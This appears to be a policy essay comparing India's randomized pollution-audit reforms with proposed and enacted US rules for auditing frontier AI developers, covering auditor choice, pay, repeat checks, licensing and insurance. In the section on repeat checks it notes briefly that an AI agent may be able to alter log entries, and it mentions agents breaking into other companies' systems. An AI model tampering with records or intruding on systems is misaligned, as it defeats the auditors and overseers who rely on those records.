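The regulator, the auditors and the plants nevertheless all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants could look for an auditor who would promise a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency brought an auditor more business.

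### Four changes tested together

The study covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The reformed system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
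- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

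The economists also arranged repeat readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to report falsely, a fall of about 80%.

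A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so this was a modest improvement on average.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Better audits might have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been willing to punish the violations they revealed.

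Several audit firms worked in both systems at the same time. The same firm reported more truthfully at the plants it had been assigned than at those that had hired it, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest or skilful auditors.

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would gain from being lenient, and without an adequate fee even an assigned auditor might skip the measurements. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in its own right. A legislature that copied only one part, such as a common fund, could not count on the same results.

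### What carries over to AI developers

Repeat checks would be fairly easy to copy when an auditor is establishing facts. Suppose an AI auditor approves 200 closed security alerts as properly handled, and a second team re-examines a random 40 of them. If the auditor wrongly approved one alert, the second team has a 20% chance of drawing it. If the auditor wrongly approved ten, the chance of drawing at least one is about

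1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89,

or 89%. Such checks should deter an auditor who is routinely lenient, though not one who does the company a single favour. Logs have one advantage over factory smoke, which can change in the days before the second visit. A log entry stays the same unless someone alters it, but an AI agent may be able to do that.

Much of an AI audit can't be checked against a fixed standard, as wastewater can be checked against a legal limit. Two evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a developer's monitoring is good enough, whereas two chemists with the same equipment should get similar readings. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up, for example, varied widely with the method. If auditors' pay depended on agreeing with a second team on such questions, they would have a reason to guess the other team's answer. It would be safer to tie pay only to facts, such as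 how long an alert went unread, and to have the second team publish its reasons when it disagrees on a matter of judgement.

Another problem is that very few organisations can audit a leading AI developer, whereas 42 audit firms worked across the two groups of plants in the first year of the experiment. If only three AI auditors were qualified, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the one it preferred even under random assignment, and it could try to stay on good terms with all three.

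The conflict of interest may also be different. Auditors in Gujarat wanted the plants' money, whereas METR takes no fee for its evaluations but needs developers to give it access. A common fund would therefore change less for METR than a right of access that developers could not withdraw. Fees will matter more if accounting and consulting firms enter the market, as they probably will once audits are compulsory. There is no evidence that today's AI evaluators file false reports as Gujarat's auditors did. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

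### Illinois makes audits compulsory

In the summer of 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, requires a large developer to retain an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor needs technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, although hardly any such standards exist yet for AI.

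The law gives auditors strong access rights. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. An Illinois auditor could therefore compare a developer's public and private risk reports. METR needed Anthropic's permission to do this in November.

The version of the Illinois bill that passed the legislature also requires a fairly detailed audit report, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The Illinois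 Attorney General can read it, and the developer must publish a summary.

But the developer still hires the auditor. After a critical report, it could presumably switch firms the following year, much as a plant in Gujarat could. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. That rules out owning shares, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again. An Illinois auditor has more to lose than a Gujarat auditor did, since the lead auditor has to sign a report that the Attorney General may read. This should discourage obvious falsehoods, but it may do less to prevent generous judgements.

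The audit also tests compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the developer's own written procedures for managing catastrophic risks. These frameworks must cover risks from internal use, so an auditor could examine a prototype like the one behind most of the July attack. However, a developer with a vague framework could pass the audit and still run its hacking evaluations badly. Because the audit is annual, an auditor might not read an alert until many months after staff had closed it.

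OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, which suggests that they find it acceptable. That could be because it is well designed or because it requires little of them. Carahsoft puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which are small sums for companies of their size.

### California licenses auditors but does not require audits

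California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes one of them, SB 813, as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The bill creates a category of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks.

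The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify and lose their status. Grounds for losing it include conflicts of interest, poor documentation and false statements in audit reports. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Those that do may pay market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result.

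That rule bans the crudest arrangement open to plants in Gujarat, which was to make payment depend on what the auditor wrote. A developer can still reward a lenient auditor with another contract, which is harder to prove and probably more common.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of McNerney's bill required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing it could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit carried out to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case. Without the presumption, developers have much less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also much less reason to seek certification at all.

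The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may sell "covered" AI audits. SB 813 defines these as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. Registered auditors may not take or seek a job with a company while they are auditing it.

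An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The official summary of the final law includes neither rule. There is a reasonable case for dropping them, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, and long bans would shrink an already small profession. But an auditor who plans to apply for a job at the company soon after the audit has nearly as much reason to be lenient as one who applies during it.

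### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would create two levels of scrutiny. A large developer would have to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with its own safety framework, and neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also need assessments by a licensed IVO.

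An Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, disclose their funding and explain their methods. The developer would still typically choose and pay its IVO, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out.

The IVO would have a harder job than an Illinois auditor, because it would have to judge whether the developer's framework, governance and monitoring are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private firm could weigh the two without the constitutional problems a serving judge would face, but it would have no agreed method for doing so.

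One part of the bill gives the IVO a reason to be strict by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke its licence if models it has verified fall short of the standard. The IVO can keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This rule is the closest the American proposals come to Gujarat's repeat readings. But if the government waits for a disaster before looking for mistakes, an IVO could be lenient for years without consequences. To prevent this, the Commerce Department would need its own experts to repeat some of the IVOs' work even when nothing seems wrong.

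The rule could also encourage IVOs to protect their licences by recommending dozens of remedies, leaving managers to guess which ones mattered. Requiring IVOs to rank their findings by urgency would help.

The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so an IVO might worry about criticising a developer the administration favoured. The bill limits that danger by listing the findings that require revocation, but some are broad, such as a finding that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete.

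According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, the bill would also override state laws that impose new auditing duties on developers. That could end Illinois's audits soon after they begin. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending in September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

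The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, and OpenAI chose its own assessors under it.

In all these American measures the developer keeps the choice that half of the plants lost in Gujarat.

| | Status | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can disqualify the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's reformed system | Experiment, 2009–2010 | Yes, yearly | The researchers, at random | A central fund | The pollution regulator |
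| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Yes, yearly | The developer | The developer | No licensing body |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by 2028 | No | A developer that wants an audit | The developer, at market rates | The Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law; register due by 2029 | No | Left to the parties | Left to the parties | The Government Operations Agency |
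| FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Yes, with extra assessments for the largest developers | The developer | The developer | The Commerce Department, for licensed IVOs |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | The developer | Depends on the agreement | No licensing body |

### The case for competing private verifiers

Supporters of IVOs want the government to set the goal and private experts to work out how to test for it. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, calls this a regulatory market, in which developers must buy oversight from government-licensed private regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a similar system. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation and sponsored SB 813.

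Supporters of private verifiers argue that legislators understand AI systems less well than developers do, and that detailed rules go out of date quickly. They say private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition gives them a reason to improve. Fathom makes this argument for the FRONTIER Act, which does not write any one testing method into law and lets the government withdraw a verifier's licence if its work proves unsound.

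The argument about flexibility is persuasive, because a statute that specified the best tests of 2024 would have been little use against the agents of July 2026. The argument about competition depends on what the buyers want. Auditors in Gujarat were licensed, and they competed so hard that their fees fell below the cost of taking the measurements.

Developers may be better customers than Gujarat's plants were. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications though no law required it to, perhaps because a credible assessment is worth more to the company. But a developer facing a bad result just before a major release could have very different priorities. Competition among auditors would be more useful if a public body assigned the work, since auditors could then win more of it by doing well in repeat checks.

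### Insurance instead of certification

The Institute for Law & AI proposes instead that developers be required to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer who underestimated the danger would have to pay for the mistake. An IVO that certifies a dangerous model may lose its licence, but it does not normally pay the victims.

Inspection and insurance have been combined before, and *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives an example from Germany. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The association became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations.

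Boilers explode one at a time, and often enough for insurers to learn what makes them dangerous. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks could be systemic and global, which makes them much harder to insure. An insurer also pays only up to its policy limit, so it would have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that cost ten times that limit from one that cost a hundred times as much. Insurers usually keep what they learn about customers private, so the public might know only that a developer was insured. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as agents breaking into another company's systems, than to the catastrophes the FRONTIER Act is about.

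Connecticut is trying a milder way of linking audits to liability. A law passed in spring 2026 lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a several-year pilot. Their certificates will help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. The pilot may show whether developers choose the strictest certifier or the easiest, though so few IVOs will produce little data.

### A common fund for auditors

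Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a fund that would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies in 2025. That is more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the most thorough audit of one developer, so the fund could afford a second team to repeat some of the work.

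An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set eligibility rules for assessors and move them to another company after a fixed period. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money. That could get the fund started quickly, but companies that contribute voluntarily can all stop at once. A compulsory levy, like the fees that nuclear plant operators pay their regulator, would be more secure.

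Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its June 2026 proposal for legislation, goes part of the way towards this idea. It would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their risk reports. In the fuller version, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic asks governments to explore licensing evaluators and to provide public or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend financially on any one developer. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish criticism of a developer's report and of its conduct during the review.

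These terms would deal with most of the financial conflict, but the developer would apparently still choose the evaluator. If three evaluators drew equal pay from a common fund, a developer could still pick the one it expected to be most lenient. An evaluator might want to be picked even without extra pay, because working inside Anthropic brings influence and knowledge that outside evaluators cannot get.

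*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* treats the choice of reviewer as a practical matter for the company. It weighs options for who could check whether a developer follows its safety framework, what they could read and how much they could disclose. It offers minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions so that a company can start with something manageable. It also lists damage to the company's reputation as a possible drawback of a review. A company that chooses its own reviewer can reduce that risk by avoiding harsh ones, so a voluntary scheme will probably need outside control of the choice eventually.

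### Would an assigned auditor be good enough?

Companies can object that an auditor they did not choose may not understand their systems. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups told legislators that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and too few resources for complex audits. These groups may exaggerate, since they represent companies that would have to pay for audits, but the shortage is real and assigning auditors would not fix it. A similar shortage drove up the price of England's council audits.

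A regulator can assign auditors and still require them to be qualified. Duflo and colleagues used only firms that the regulator had already certified, and gave each firm work in proportion to its number of audit teams. An AI regulator could keep separate lists of specialists in computer security, biological risks and agent monitoring, and assign a lead auditor who draws on those lists.

Gujarat's auditors needed little time to learn how a new plant worked. An AI auditor might need weeks to understand a developer's monitoring tools, and any replacement would have to learn them again. A term of two or three years, paid for in advance, would make the learning worthwhile. The second team could change more often, because it would repeat only selected checks.

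A developer may also have good reason to distrust a particular auditor, such as one that has done paid work for a competitor. It could be allowed to strike one name from the list before the draw, as Boeing would have been under its rejected plea agreement. Striking one of four qualified auditors raises the chance of drawing the developer's favourite from one in four to one in three, but striking one of only two lets the developer choose its auditor. Until there are more qualified auditors, it would be better to make the developer give a reason for its objection, which the regulator could reject.

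Leicht worries that staff will stop talking when officials join their chat channel, and this worry also applies to assigned auditors. Staff may well tell more at first to an auditor the company invited. Assigned auditors would depend more on a legal right to read logs, minutes and unredacted reports, and on rules that protect employees who speak to them.

A legislature that thinks there are too few auditors to assign them to developers could start with repeat checks and let developers keep choosing their own auditors. Illinois could set this up before its first audits in 2028, with a second team re-examining a fifth of the records each auditor approved. Duflo and colleagues would expect only a weak effect, because an auditor who wants next year's contract would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.
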